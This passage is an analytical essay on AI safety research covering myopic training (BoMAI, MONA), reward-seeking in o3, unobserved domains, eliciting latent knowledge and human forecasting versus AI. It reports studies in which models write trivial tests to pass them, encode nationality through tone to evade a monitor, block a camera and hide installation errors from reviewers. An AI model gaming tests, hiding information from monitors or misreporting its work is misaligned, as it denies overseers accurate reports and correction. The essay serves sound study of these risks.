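Some researchers have tried to guarantee a short horizon by design. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes BoMAI ("boxed myopic artificial intelligence"), a variant of Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room and exchanges text with a human operator, who also gives it rewards. It maximises only the reward for the current session. When the operator presses the button to leave the room, the session ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn no reward.

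The agent can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving. By then every reward for the session is fixed, so power in the outside world can't increase them. AIXI has no such limit, and Cohen and colleagues argue that it would eventually seize power over the people who control its reward.

The design has a gap, because the agent must learn for itself where its rewards come from. It might conclude that its true reward is a number in the computer's memory, which somebody could change later. As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, this theory fits the agent's experience as well as the correct one does. An agent that believed it would have a reason to trick the operator into arranging such a change.

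Cohen and colleagues close the gap by making the agent favour theories that need little memory during a session. They assume that tracking both the room and the outside world takes more memory than tracking the room alone. They prove that if this is true and the memory penalty is severe enough, the agent will almost certainly settle on a harmless theory in the end. They also prove that it eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, whom it consults less and less often.

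The evidence for the assumption is slight and comes from ten simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole, in which larger environments tended to go with wider neural networks. The safety result also holds only in the long run. An earlier version of the paper, *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), suggests that the mentor could teach the agent early on that it gets no reward after the door opens, but it offers only informal arguments about that early period. Nobody could build the agent as described, because it would have to simulate the entire world many times. It would also have an incentive to give convincing answers, which would be correct only to the extent that the operator can recognise correct ones.

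Even a perfect version of BoMAI would not settle Christiano's and Kosoy's worry. BoMAI's designers write its goal into the algorithm, but a neural network acquires its goals in training. A network in the same room could have learned goals involving the outside world, and the locked door would only delay its pursuit of them.

### MONA

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed a method that works with ordinary neural networks. Its name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Normal reinforcement learning trains each action to increase the discounted sum of current and later rewards. MONA sets the discount factor γ to 0, which leaves only the current reward, r₀, and adds an approval score, a₀:

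G = r₀ + a₀

An overseer, either a person or another AI system, sets a₀ by judging how useful the action will be later, and must judge this without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but training rewards only steps that look sensible to the overseer in advance.

MONA is meant to prevent a kind of reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the developers would not want. The hacks it is meant to prevent take at least two steps, with an early step that sets up a later one. Barak and Edelman's developer would commit such a hack if it wrote a faulty test for its own future use.

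The first experiment of Farquhar and colleagues comes close to that example. A language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, and its code passed them but did badly on better, hidden tests. Under MONA, with the same scores for each step, the model earned less measured reward but wrote better code. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at the task to have much left to learn, and they think this instruction may have subtly affected the results.

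This supports Barak and Edelman's reasoning but limits how far one can rely on it. As they said, a system rewarded for each step separately had no reason to rig its own tests. But connecting two steps was enough to create a reason, and this kind of multi-step training has become more common since they wrote.

In another experiment, a model had to decide on loan applications without considering nationality. It first rewrote each application with the nationality removed, then made its decision from the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly and the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's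 identical finances with suspicion. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

The loan experiment provides little evidence about whether penalties teach models to hide things, as they do in Christiano's story about tampering. The researchers once reversed the penalty by accident, so that the monitor rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still hid the information. They think it already tended not to mention nationality before this training. The smuggling therefore seems to have come from the reward for the final decision.

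The last experiment used a simple grid on which an agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the game once it saw a box go in. Agents trained with a longer horizon learned to block the camera with one box and then push both in, while an agent trained with MONA did not. But when the researchers made the approval scores less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the job well, which brings back some of the risk.

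MONA's main drawback is that it loses good strategies the overseer would not recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have rated it poorly. The researchers do not recommend MONA for current systems, whose mistakes they consider limited enough to find and correct in other ways.

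The method also does not prevent single-step hacks, such as code that detects the expected tests and prints the right answers. It fails if approval depends on results. When the researchers based the approval score on how a fixed copy of the model completed the loan task, the smuggling returned. MONA removes training's incentive for multi-step hacks, but a model might attempt them for other reasons.

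A MONA agent is difficult to classify because its training horizon is a single step but it may carry out a plan whose benefits come years later. In the LessWrong discussion, Edelman considered a similar agent, whose reward depends on the predicted long-term consequences of its actions. He called it a possible middle ground but felt it was closer to a long-term agent. For safety, the classification seems less important than the fact that the foresight comes from the overseer, who can refuse to approve any step whose purpose is unclear.

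### Reward-seeking during one training run

Barak and Edelman treat a trained system as a maximiser of its training objective, and researchers have begun to test how far real models fit that description. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark and colleagues from OpenAI and the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research looked for reward-seeking, which means doing whatever the system believes its grader rewards.

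The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement-learning run without safety training, and trained them further on invented documents. The documents stated as fact that the grader wants one thing and the users or developers want another. The preferences had to conflict because a model that learns only that the grader likes a certain style of code may assume that users like it too. Later versions sided more with the grader.

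One possible explanation is that varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. A model that works out what the grader will reward can use that approach on every kind of task, instead of needing a new trick for each one.

The o3 results give some support to Barak and Edelman's assumption, since the model acted more like a reward maximiser as training went on. But they do not show whether its goals were short-term or long-term. A model whose goal is a high score on the current task would choose what the grader rewards, and so would a model that cooperates to protect a distant goal, as in Christiano's second mechanism. Performing well to avoid being changed works in every environment, so varied training might favour that strategy too.

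Researchers could test for a longer horizon with a similar experiment, by convincing a model that a poor score on the current task would lead to much easier grading on later ones. A model that cares only about the current task would still do its best. If the model failed deliberately, it would be doing what Barak and Edelman said their software developer would not do.

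## Access to domains that humans cannot observe

Developers can watch everything a model does in training and still not know whether it is aiming at the current task or at something much later. Blind spots like this suggest another way to distinguish narrow from general AI. A system is narrow if it works only where people can see and assess what it does, and general if it can perceive or act beyond those areas.

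Nobody seems to have used exactly this criterion to define narrow AI. LessWrong's glossary entry *Narrow AI* defines the term by how limited the domain is, whether or not people can observe it. Vanessa Kosoy has written about keeping an AI ignorant of a chosen domain, which is close to the reverse. The criterion therefore combines related ideas, mostly from research on how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

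A definition that counts access to domains humans cannot observe covers skills that the usual measures of breadth leave out. Tests based on human abilities contain only tasks that people can do, so a system gets no credit for skill in a domain that no person can perceive.

### Four reasons for not observing

People may be unable to observe a domain because they have no sensors there. For example, they cannot hear a phone call between an AI agent and a supplier unless somebody records it, or see what a program does on a computer its owners have forgotten about. A new sensor can fix this if the AI system cannot tamper with it.

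Events may also happen too fast for people to follow. On 1 August 2012 a faulty program at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, sent more than four million orders to the stock market while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that the firm lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes. Its staff knew something was wrong but could not find the fault in time. Slowing a system down or building in automatic stops can help, but neither helps people understand what happened.

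There may be too many events for people to check them all. Suppose an agent takes a million actions a day and reviewers examine a random 1% of them. If ten of the actions are harmful, the chance that the reviewers miss all ten is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. If 300 are harmful, the chance of missing them all falls to about 5%. Sampling therefore usually finds common faults but often misses rare ones, including disastrous ones.

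Finally, people may see something without understanding it. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs via Deep Learning* (2018), by Ryan Poplin, Avinash Varadarajan and colleagues at Google, reports that a neural network trained on photographs of the back of the eye could tell men from women. Given one photograph of each, it would identify which was which about 97% of the time. Eye doctors had examined such photographs for decades without knowing that they contained this information. More sensors would not have helped, because the doctors could already see every pixel.

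People can have the same trouble judging an AI system itself. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Do any humans have the general-intelligence property?* argues that people cannot clearly tell from visible behaviour alone whether a system is a weak AGI, at or below the human level, or a very capable system that falls short of AGI.

Many developers use other AI systems as monitors, because a program can read a million actions a day. This makes a domain observed only if people have good reason to trust the monitor. Otherwise, developers have only added a second system that people cannot check. Monitoring also seems to be getting harder as models become more capable.

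### Rich domains and uncontainable agents

Even someone who sees everything a system does may be unable to work out what it could do next. *Rich domain*, an article on the Alignment Forum, calls a domain rich, relative to human intelligence, to the extent that it meets two conditions. Its strategies are too numerous and irregular for people to search through all the best ones, and its known rules do not make it easy to prove that some event cannot happen or that some goal cannot be achieved.

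Noughts and crosses, as an abstract game, meets neither condition. Chess meets the first, but its rules still guarantee some things, such as that a player with only a king left can never give checkmate. The article's examples run from abstract noughts and crosses through chess and Go to a real game of noughts and crosses, then the human brain, the internet and the real world. A real game of noughts and crosses comes after abstract Go because a real player can also bribe the opponent or swap the pieces when nobody is looking, and the rules of the game don't limit such actions.

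In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) uses a related term for agents, calling an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain when people cannot hold all of its possible strategies in their minds and cannot make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice on the board, but the novice can easily contain it in the wider world because it will not act outside the game.

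When people can't predict an agent's strategies, the usual reason is that the agent is smarter. Someone who could predict every move Deep Blue would make could play chess at least as well by making those moves. But Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that in a rich domain, an AI that is less competent than people overall could still surprise them by searching among strategies that people find hard to think about.

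Uncontainability and lack of observation are different problems. A chess novice sees every move on the board but cannot foresee the next one. An engineer cannot see a simple pump in a sealed chamber but can list everything it might do. The difficulty is greatest when people can neither watch a system nor rule anything out in advance.

### Plans that look identical

One can state the criterion more exactly by dividing the state of the world at time t into two parts, (xₜ, yₜ). People can see and assess xₜ, but not yₜ. If the system takes action aₜ, the next state is

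(xₜ₊₁, yₜ₊₁) = f(xₜ, yₜ, aₜ)

where f stands for the way the world works. A system stays within the observed domain if its choices do not depend on y and its actions do not change y. Taken literally, no machine would pass, since every computer warms the air around it. It makes more sense to count only changes in y that people would care about or that later affect x.

Things that people see but do not understand belong partly to y. For a long computer program, x contains the text, and y includes the fact that line 40,000 has a security flaw.

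Suppose an AI system controls a water company's pump, and the company sees only how much water arrives each day. Plan A runs the pump at a steady speed, which adds 1 unit of wear to a bearing each day. Plan B keeps changing the speed and adds 4 units. Both deliver 100 units of water a day until the wear reaches 400 and the pump stops. Engineers replace the bearing once a year, so the pump never fails under plan A.

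| Day | Water under A (x) | Water under B (x) | Wear under A (y) | Wear under B (y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 4 |
| 50 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 200 |
| 99 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 396 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 400 |

The company cannot tell the plans apart for 99 days. If developers train the system on simulated months and reward it for water delivered, both plans earn the same reward and training favours neither. If plan B delivered 101 units a day, training would favour B.

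Planning horizon depends partly on what people can observe. Barak and Edelman define short-term work as work that people can judge when it is finished. Because the wear is hidden, nobody can fully judge a day of pumping for more than three months, so it does not meet this definition, although it seems to. A sensor can shorten that wait. With a vibration gauge on the bearing, the company might notice the difference on the first day.

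Waiting works only if y eventually affects x. If plan B instead released into the water a harmless-looking chemical that nobody tests for, the delivery figures could stay identical forever, and a longer review would be no better than a short one.

### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu imagine a case in which people may never learn the hidden facts. An AI guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery too complicated for a person to operate, and the owners watch through a camera.

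The AI includes a predictor, a neural network that takes a proposed series of actions and predicts what the camera will show. The AI looks for actions whose predicted footage people would approve of. One such series might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the lens. The footage, x, would then look perfect, but y would include an empty vault.

To predict the footage correctly, the predictor probably has to represent the theft in its calculations. Christiano, Cotra and Xu call such information latent knowledge, and the problem is how to extract it. An obvious approach is to train another component, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. People would train the reporter on cases where they know the answer.

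Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. A "direct translator" reports what the predictor represents as true. A "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the footage would believe and reports that instead. Their answers differ only when the footage misleads people, and no training example covers a deception that people cannot detect. Better-informed supervisors would detect more deceptions, but a reporter could learn to simulate those supervisors too.

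Developers could also penalise complicated reporters, in the hope that telling the truth is simpler than modelling a person. That may work in many cases. But if the predictor describes the world in terms very unlike human ones, a reporter that translates those terms could be more complicated than one that imitates a person. The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, offered prizes for better ideas in early 2022. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, but nobody submitted a complete solution.

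Some experimental results are more encouraging. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Alex Mallen, Nora Belrose and colleagues trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then looked for the correct answers in the models' internal activity, using simple classifiers called probes. On a standard measure of how well answers separate true statements from false ones, the best probe closed 89% of the gap between the models' truthful and untruthful answers, and 75% on questions harder than those it had trained on.

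The second figure matters more because people who supervise a very capable AI would have to train a probe on questions they can answer and use it on questions they can't. However, the researchers had deliberately made these models give wrong answers and knew every correct answer. We can't tell from these results whether a probe would work on a model whose understanding of the world differs greatly from ours.

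With a full solution, people could reliably learn what an AI knows by asking it. They could then observe the hidden domain, and the AI would change from general to narrow under this criterion without losing any ability. The classification therefore depends on what people can observe as well as on what the AI can do.

### Human feedback on partial observations

Hidden facts can also distort training directly. Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pieces of a model's work and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Leon Lang, Davis Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when people see only part of what the model did.

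In one example, an agent installs software while a reviewer sees only the log, the text that the installation prints. The agent can hide error messages or choose a setting that prints far more detail than the user wants. Suppose that success is worth 1, failure is worth 0, and a reviewer who sees a log without errors puts the chance of success at 90%. Suppose also that a very detailed log proves success but annoys the user, which reduces the value by 0.05.

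| What happens | True value | Reviewer's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Installation fails, errors visible | 0 | 0 |
| Installation fails, errors hidden | 0 | 0.9 |
| Installation succeeds, ordinary log | 1 | 0.9 |
| Installation succeeds, very detailed log | 0.95 | 0.95 |

An agent trained on the reviewer's estimates learns to hide errors when it fails, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, and to print too much when it succeeds, which they call overjustification. It can learn to hide errors without any wish to deceive, because hiding them earned better scores.

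They prove that, under certain assumptions, at least one of these faults must appear whenever such training leads to a policy that is not truly the best. The main step is short. For any policy, averaged over everything it does,

true value = estimated value − overestimation + underestimation

Overestimation is the average amount by which the reviewer rates the work too highly, and underestimation is the average amount by which the reviewer rates it too low. Training maximises estimated value, so the policy it produces has an estimated value at least as high as the truly best policy's, but its true value is lower. Since estimated value equals true value plus overestimation minus underestimation, the trained policy must produce more overestimation than the best policy, less underestimation, or both.

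Lang and colleagues also asked whether developers could correct for the problem if they knew exactly what the reviewer sees and how the reviewer forms beliefs. Sometimes developers can recover the true values, except for a constant that doesn't affect any choice. In other realistic cases, several different sets of values would have produced the same feedback, so developers can't tell which is right, however much feedback they collect.

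This is stronger evidence than the vault example that unobserved domains matter, because it involves a common training method and an ordinary task. It also shows that a hidden domain as small as a few lines of missing error messages can cause trouble.

### Keeping knowledge of people from an AI

Developers could try to keep an AI from observing people, instead of restricting its access to domains that people cannot observe. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) that researchers should put more effort into systems that do not model humans.

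Kumar and Garrabrant argue that human checks are more informative when an AI knows nothing about people. If such an AI designs a bridge and the design looks good to an engineer, the engineer's opinion is independent evidence. If the AI has a detailed model of the engineer, it might have looked for a design that this engineer would approve of, so approval is much weaker evidence. An AI cannot deliberately keep x looking normal without some idea of what people would notice. Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that a sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer.

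Kosoy sketched a formal version of the idea in her shortform, a page for brief notes on LessWrong. There are two domains, such as engineering and human behaviour, each with its own questions, correct answers and penalties for error. The aim is an algorithm that learns to do well in the first domain while learning as little as possible about the second.

One could test for leaked knowledge by giving one person the trained system and a few facts about human behaviour, and another person only the facts. If the first person predicts human behaviour no better than the second, little has leaked. The test would be hard to pass when the domains overlap, because an AI that designs good chairs has learned something about the human body, and one that designs good road signs has learned something about attention.

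Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledged several difficulties. Many of the most useful jobs require knowledge of people, and it is hard to specify a task well without referring to what people want. Data can also contain information about people that nobody meant to include. Today's language models are an extreme case, since they learn mainly from text that people wrote. Removing their knowledge of people would require starting over with a different kind of system.

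Keeping knowledge of people from an AI would make planned deception harder, but it would not prevent deceptive habits that training rewards. Lang and colleagues' example suggests that an agent could learn by trial and error to hide its mistakes, with no concept of a reviewer. A system that knows nothing about people could also harm them unintentionally, since it may not know, for example, that they need clean air.

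The proposal still seems promising for tasks that have little to do with people and that a machine can check, such as finding a stronger alloy or a shorter proof, but it will not work for running a company.

### Microscopes and markets

As a definition of general AI, the criterion gives some absurd results because it includes systems that do only one job. Software that counts bacteria in microscope images would qualify because bacteria are invisible to the naked eye. The eye network would qualify because it detects something that doctors do not, and the pump controller would qualify because it changes wear that nobody measures.

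A microscope arguably moves bacteria from y to x by giving people access to them, since people know how lenses work and can compare its images with other tests. This argument works less well for the eye network, which gives the doctor an answer but doesn't show what it detected.

The criterion also misclassifies some broadly capable AI as narrow. An AI that could do any job a person can would count as narrow if people could see and understand its every action and reason. Few people would call such an AI narrow, though it may be exactly the kind they should want.

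A reply in the discussion of *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non-agentic AI* makes a similar point about objectives. The writer had described AI systems that optimise for things people can easily measure, and a critic read this as a claim about narrow systems. The writer answered that easy measurement was "mostly orthogonal", or largely unrelated, to whether a system is narrow or acts as an agent. The same seems true of observation in general, because how much people can see depends on supervision, and a system with any range of skills can be supervised well or badly.

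One can repair the criterion by counting a system as general only if it has access to a domain that is both unobserved and rich, where people can neither see what the system does nor set firm limits on what it could do. The pump controller becomes narrow again, because an engineer can work out the worst that any pattern of speeds could do to the bearing. The bacteria counter and the eye network also become narrow, as long as they only produce numbers and labels for a person to use. However, the transparent AI remains narrow, so the repaired criterion is still a better guide to oversight than to breadth.

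### The five cases

AlphaZero is narrow on either version, because people see the whole board and the rules fix what the program can do.

The trajectory planner is also narrow. It tries more routes than anyone could follow, but engineers only need to check the one it recommends.

The result for the language model answering one question depends on the question and the reader. Anyone can judge a limerick, but if the reply gives the dose of an unfamiliar medicine, a pharmacist can check it and most patients can't. The same reply may therefore lie in an observed domain for one reader and partly outside it for another. The reply can affect the wider world only through what the reader does with it, which limits the system's reach but doesn't remove it.

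An automated trading system acts in an unobserved domain, because its trades are too fast and too numerous for people to follow. Its owners have complete records, but these don't always make events easy to understand. After the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation. The system is therefore general by the simple version of the criterion, although it is narrow by both measures of breadth. Under the repaired version, whether it is general depends on the limits placed on it. If it can only place orders, with a firm cap on its positions, its owners can bound their own losses much better than its effect on other traders' programs.

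The agent that runs a company is general under either version, and all four reasons why humans might not observe a domain apply to it. It may negotiate in unrecorded conversations, change prices faster than staff can follow, send more messages than anyone can read, and pursue a strategy that the board can read but not evaluate. The board could solve much of the first three problems by requiring recordings, delays and regular audits. It would still be unable to evaluate the strategy, which is the same difficulty that made this agent long-term in Barak and Edelman's sense.

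## Whether planning further ahead gives AI an advantage

A board that cannot evaluate an AI's ten-year strategy must either trust the AI or reject the strategy. The board loses little by rejecting it if such strategies rarely beat simpler ones, which Barak and Edelman think is usually the case. They claim that skill at processing information brings diminishing returns as the planning horizon grows, so AI would be much more useful as an engineer than as a chief executive. If they are right, a hostile AI would gain little from its ability to plan decades ahead.

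### Errors that double

The argument starts from prediction, because choosing a plan requires some idea of where it will lead. Over a short horizon, a sophisticated model predicts much better than a crude one. But many real systems are chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start lead to large differences later. Past some point, more intelligence doesn't improve predictions, because even the best model does no better than a simple rule, such as expecting next 1 July to be about as warm as an average 1 July.

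Some arithmetic shows how severe this limit can be. Suppose a forecaster measures today's conditions with an error ε, the error doubles every d days, and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches size E. After t days the error is ε × 2^(t/d), so the forecast stays useful for

T = d × log₂(E/ε)

If d is two days and E is 32 times ε, the forecast is useful for ten days. Measuring twice as accurately adds only two days. Extending the horizon from ten days to thirty would take measurements about 1,000 times as accurate.

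Barak and Edelman's main evidence is the history of weather forecasting. Technology has made forecasts much more accurate, but accuracy still falls sharply with each additional day ahead, and heavy computation is useful only for forecasts of days to weeks. They think economic forecasting is similar.

They also cite Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies "superforecasters", people who predict world events unusually well. Tetlock advises forecasters to skip "clocklike" questions, where a rule of thumb is good enough, and "cloud-like" ones, where even elaborate statistics do no better than random guessing. Effort helps most on questions in the "Goldilocks zone" between them.

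This evidence makes it plausible that there is a limit to how far ahead planning is useful, but does not show where that limit is. Tetlock's advice concerns the methods people have now, and better technology has already extended the limit for weather. The comparison with weather also omits that planners can act on their predictions and revise a plan when something unexpected happens. A reader of the essay added that an AI would need to find only one elaborate strategy that works, so Barak and Edelman have to explain why none would.

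### Test scores of Swedish leaders

Barak and Edelman's other evidence comes from people. They used a study by Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues that gives average cognitive scores for Swedish men, based on army entrance tests. The average man scores about 5, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of about 2.

| Occupation | Average score | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
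|---|---|---|
| Heads of firms with 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 675 |
| Heads of firms with 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 1,046 |
| Heads of firms with 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 568 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 640 |

Barak and Edelman argue that if information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers on cognitive tests. The heads of the largest firms score less than one standard deviation above average, and lower than doctors, who earn a third as much. Firms that pay so well could presumably hire cleverer people if that helped.

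The figures show that a person can lead a large organisation without an exceptional test score, but they are much weaker evidence about planning horizons. Medical schools select students by their grades, so doctors' scores partly reflect the entry requirements. Lawyers and judges score almost the same as the heads of large firms, and among company heads the average score rises with the size of the firm. The data also cover only the range of human ability, whereas Barak and Edelman accept for the sake of argument that an AI could be far more capable than anyone alive.

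Vanessa Kosoy objected that the tests miss much of what leaders need, such as business acumen, charisma or military genius. She argued that beyond some level, people differ mainly in which domains they are good at, and a single score stops being useful. Barak replied that success depends on the match between leader and situation, since Steve Jobs built up Apple but failed with his other computer company, NeXT. Kosoy answered that the same is true of a mathematician who proves one great theorem but makes no progress on another problem. Circumstances matter in both cases, but a large enough gap in talent can still produce very one-sided results. This seems right, and the Swedish scores cannot rule it out.

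### Systems that keep growing

Kosoy also thought that Barak and Edelman had misapplied chaos theory. The result they rely on holds for bounded systems, whose states stay within a limited range, as temperatures do. In many such systems, the starting conditions eventually stop mattering, and only a fixed pattern of probabilities remains. But wealth and technology have kept growing for a very long time and are still far from their physical limits, so they have not settled into such a pattern.

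In a growing system, an early difference can last and even increase. If two equally rich countries grow at 2% and 3% a year, the second is 2.7 times as rich after a century. Someone who could work out today which policy produces the extra percentage point would have a large advantage in the long run, even if they could not predict recessions.

She added that events happen on many timescales. A planner can plan for the slow processes first and then fit the faster ones to them. For example, a government might choose the site of a port based on coastlines and trade routes, which change over decades, and then arrange construction around the weather week by week, without having to predict storms years ahead.

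Barak answered that the future can be split into a predictable component, like steady economic growth, and a chaotic one that amounts to noise over the long run. A fairly simple rule captures the predictable component best. Complex rules are more sensitive to noise, so simple ones contribute most of the accuracy. He cited theorems about Boolean functions, which turn a list of yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no output.

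Suppose a forecaster has 100 facts and a 5% chance of being wrong about each one. A rule that depends on a single fact gives the correct output 95% of the time. A rule that depends on whether the number of true facts is even gives the correct output only about half the time, because a single mistake reverses the answer. But if the forecaster's error rate falls to 0.1%, the second rule is right 91% of the time. Complex rules therefore become useful again with better information, which a more capable AI might be able to collect.

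Kosoy considered the argument suspect unless Barak could make it more rigorous. It also applies to prediction more than to planning. A simple trend may be the best forecast of national income in thirty years, but a government can't use it to work out which law would raise that income.

### Why a poor model favours a short horizon

Research on reinforcement learning gives some support to both sides. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015), Nan Jiang, Alex Kulesza, Satinder Singh and Richard Lewis study an agent that learns a model of its environment from limited data and then plans as though the model were correct. They measure the agent's success over a long horizon but have it plan with a smaller discount factor γ, which shortens its planning horizon.

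They prove a limit on how much reward the agent can lose compared with the best possible policy. The limit is the sum of the loss from ignoring later rewards, which shrinks as the planning horizon grows, and the loss from relying on a faulty model, which grows with the horizon and shrinks as the agent collects more data. With little data, a short horizon can therefore do better even when the goal is long-term reward. In their experiments on small, randomly generated problems, the best horizon became longer as the data improved.

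The second term grows because a longer horizon gives more policies a chance of looking best, and some of them look good only because of errors in the model. Imagine a company that has to choose a product. Its familiar product earns 10 this year and nothing later. Ten new products each earn 8 this year, and one of them, though nobody knows which, will earn another 5 in the future. A planner who considers only this year picks the familiar product and earns 10. A planner who looks further ahead picks whichever new product the model recommends. If the model identifies the right one with probability a, this planner earns on average

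8 + 5a

That comes to 9 if a is 0.2, which is worse than looking only one year ahead, and 12 if a is 0.8. Looking further ahead does better only when a is above 0.4. The harm comes from trusting the model too much, since a planner who knew how unreliable it was would stay with the familiar product.

Suppose also that the model has to correctly predict every year until the payoff. The accuracy a then falls with each additional year, just as an agent's chance of finishing a task falls with each additional step. Once a drops below 0.4, looking ahead is no longer worthwhile.

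| Accuracy per year | Furthest payoff worth planning for |
|---|---|
| 90% | 8 years |
| 95% | 17 years |
| 99% | 91 years |

Here too, cutting the error rate tenfold lengthens the horizon roughly tenfold, whereas in the chaotic system above it would add less than a week. The value of greater intelligence for long plans therefore depends heavily on how errors grow. Business and politics probably contain both kinds of error, but neither Barak and Edelman nor Kosoy measured how much of each they contain.

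### AI against expert forecasters

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more testable claim in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They argued that chance creates an "irreducible error" in such forecasts and that people are already close to that minimum.

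Researchers have sometimes tested AI on past events, but the answers can leak into the material a model reads. *AI Forecasting in 2026* explains that Metaculus, a forecasting platform, distrusts such tests for this reason. Metaculus's own tournaments use questions about the future.

*FutureEval Spring Results* describes the tournament Metaculus ran from January to April 2026. Ten professional forecasters with excellent records answered 99 questions that AI systems, or bots, also answered. Typical questions were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by mid-March. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it. The bots answered in the last hour and a half and could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their results on other questions and combined their answers into a team forecast.

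When the answer to a question turns out to be yes, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

A score of 0 means that the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals did better.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
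| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

If the professionals gave the actual outcome of a yes-or-no question a 60% chance, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 49%, and a score of −0.26 means they gave it 59.8%. The summer difference, reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), was far too small to be statistically significant. However, four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

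Other comparisons gave similar results. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, measures accuracy by the Brier score. This is the average squared gap between a forecast and what happened, so lower is better. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the best model 0.017 points behind superforecasters, or about a year of progress, and projected parity for November 2026. Parity seems to have come sooner, because in July the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

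Good Judgment, a company that provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, disputed this in *Not So Fast*. The company points out that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from people who rarely updated them and worked largely alone, although teams do better. It also suspects that AI systems copy the market prices they see. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

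These are good objections to ForecastBench, but the Metaculus tournaments avoid the first ones by using a current team that can discuss its forecasts. The point about copying applies to people too. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that none of ForecastBench's entrants, including the superforecasters, clearly beat the market prices they had received, after allowing for the number of entrants.

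AI has also done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open competition. Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that in the spring 2026 cup, which had about fifty questions, people took the first two places and an AI came third. An AI then won a seasonal cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). A single win on so few questions involves a lot of luck.

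Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has therefore held so far, since AI has matched people but not meaningfully outperformed them. But the two may be level because both have reached the limit set by chance, or because AI is still improving and has only just reached the human level. If the gap between them stays near zero over the next few tournaments, that would support the first explanation.

How much forecasting can still improve probably depends on the question. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* contrasts sports games, where much depends on chance, with the effects of cheap AI labour, which someone who understood economics deeply enough might be able to work out almost completely.

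AI's current strength seems to come more from speed than from deep insight. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says that a year earlier he doubted AI could compete with the best forecasters, but he now thinks it is close. He says a language model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. Preseen, an AI forecasting company he works with, has an agent that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question. He still thinks AI's judgement is generally worse than people's, but that judgement matters less when a forecaster has time to look everything up.

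### From months to years

Most of these questions resolve within months, well short of the horizons Barak and Edelman had in mind. Parity on the questions is therefore consistent with both their argument and Kosoy's.

Evidence at longer range comes from human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked forecasts that superforecasters and specialists had made in 2022 on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate. This could mean that specialist knowledge adds little when forecasting up to three years ahead, as Barak and Edelman would expect, or that the superforecasters' general skill made up for what they didn't know.

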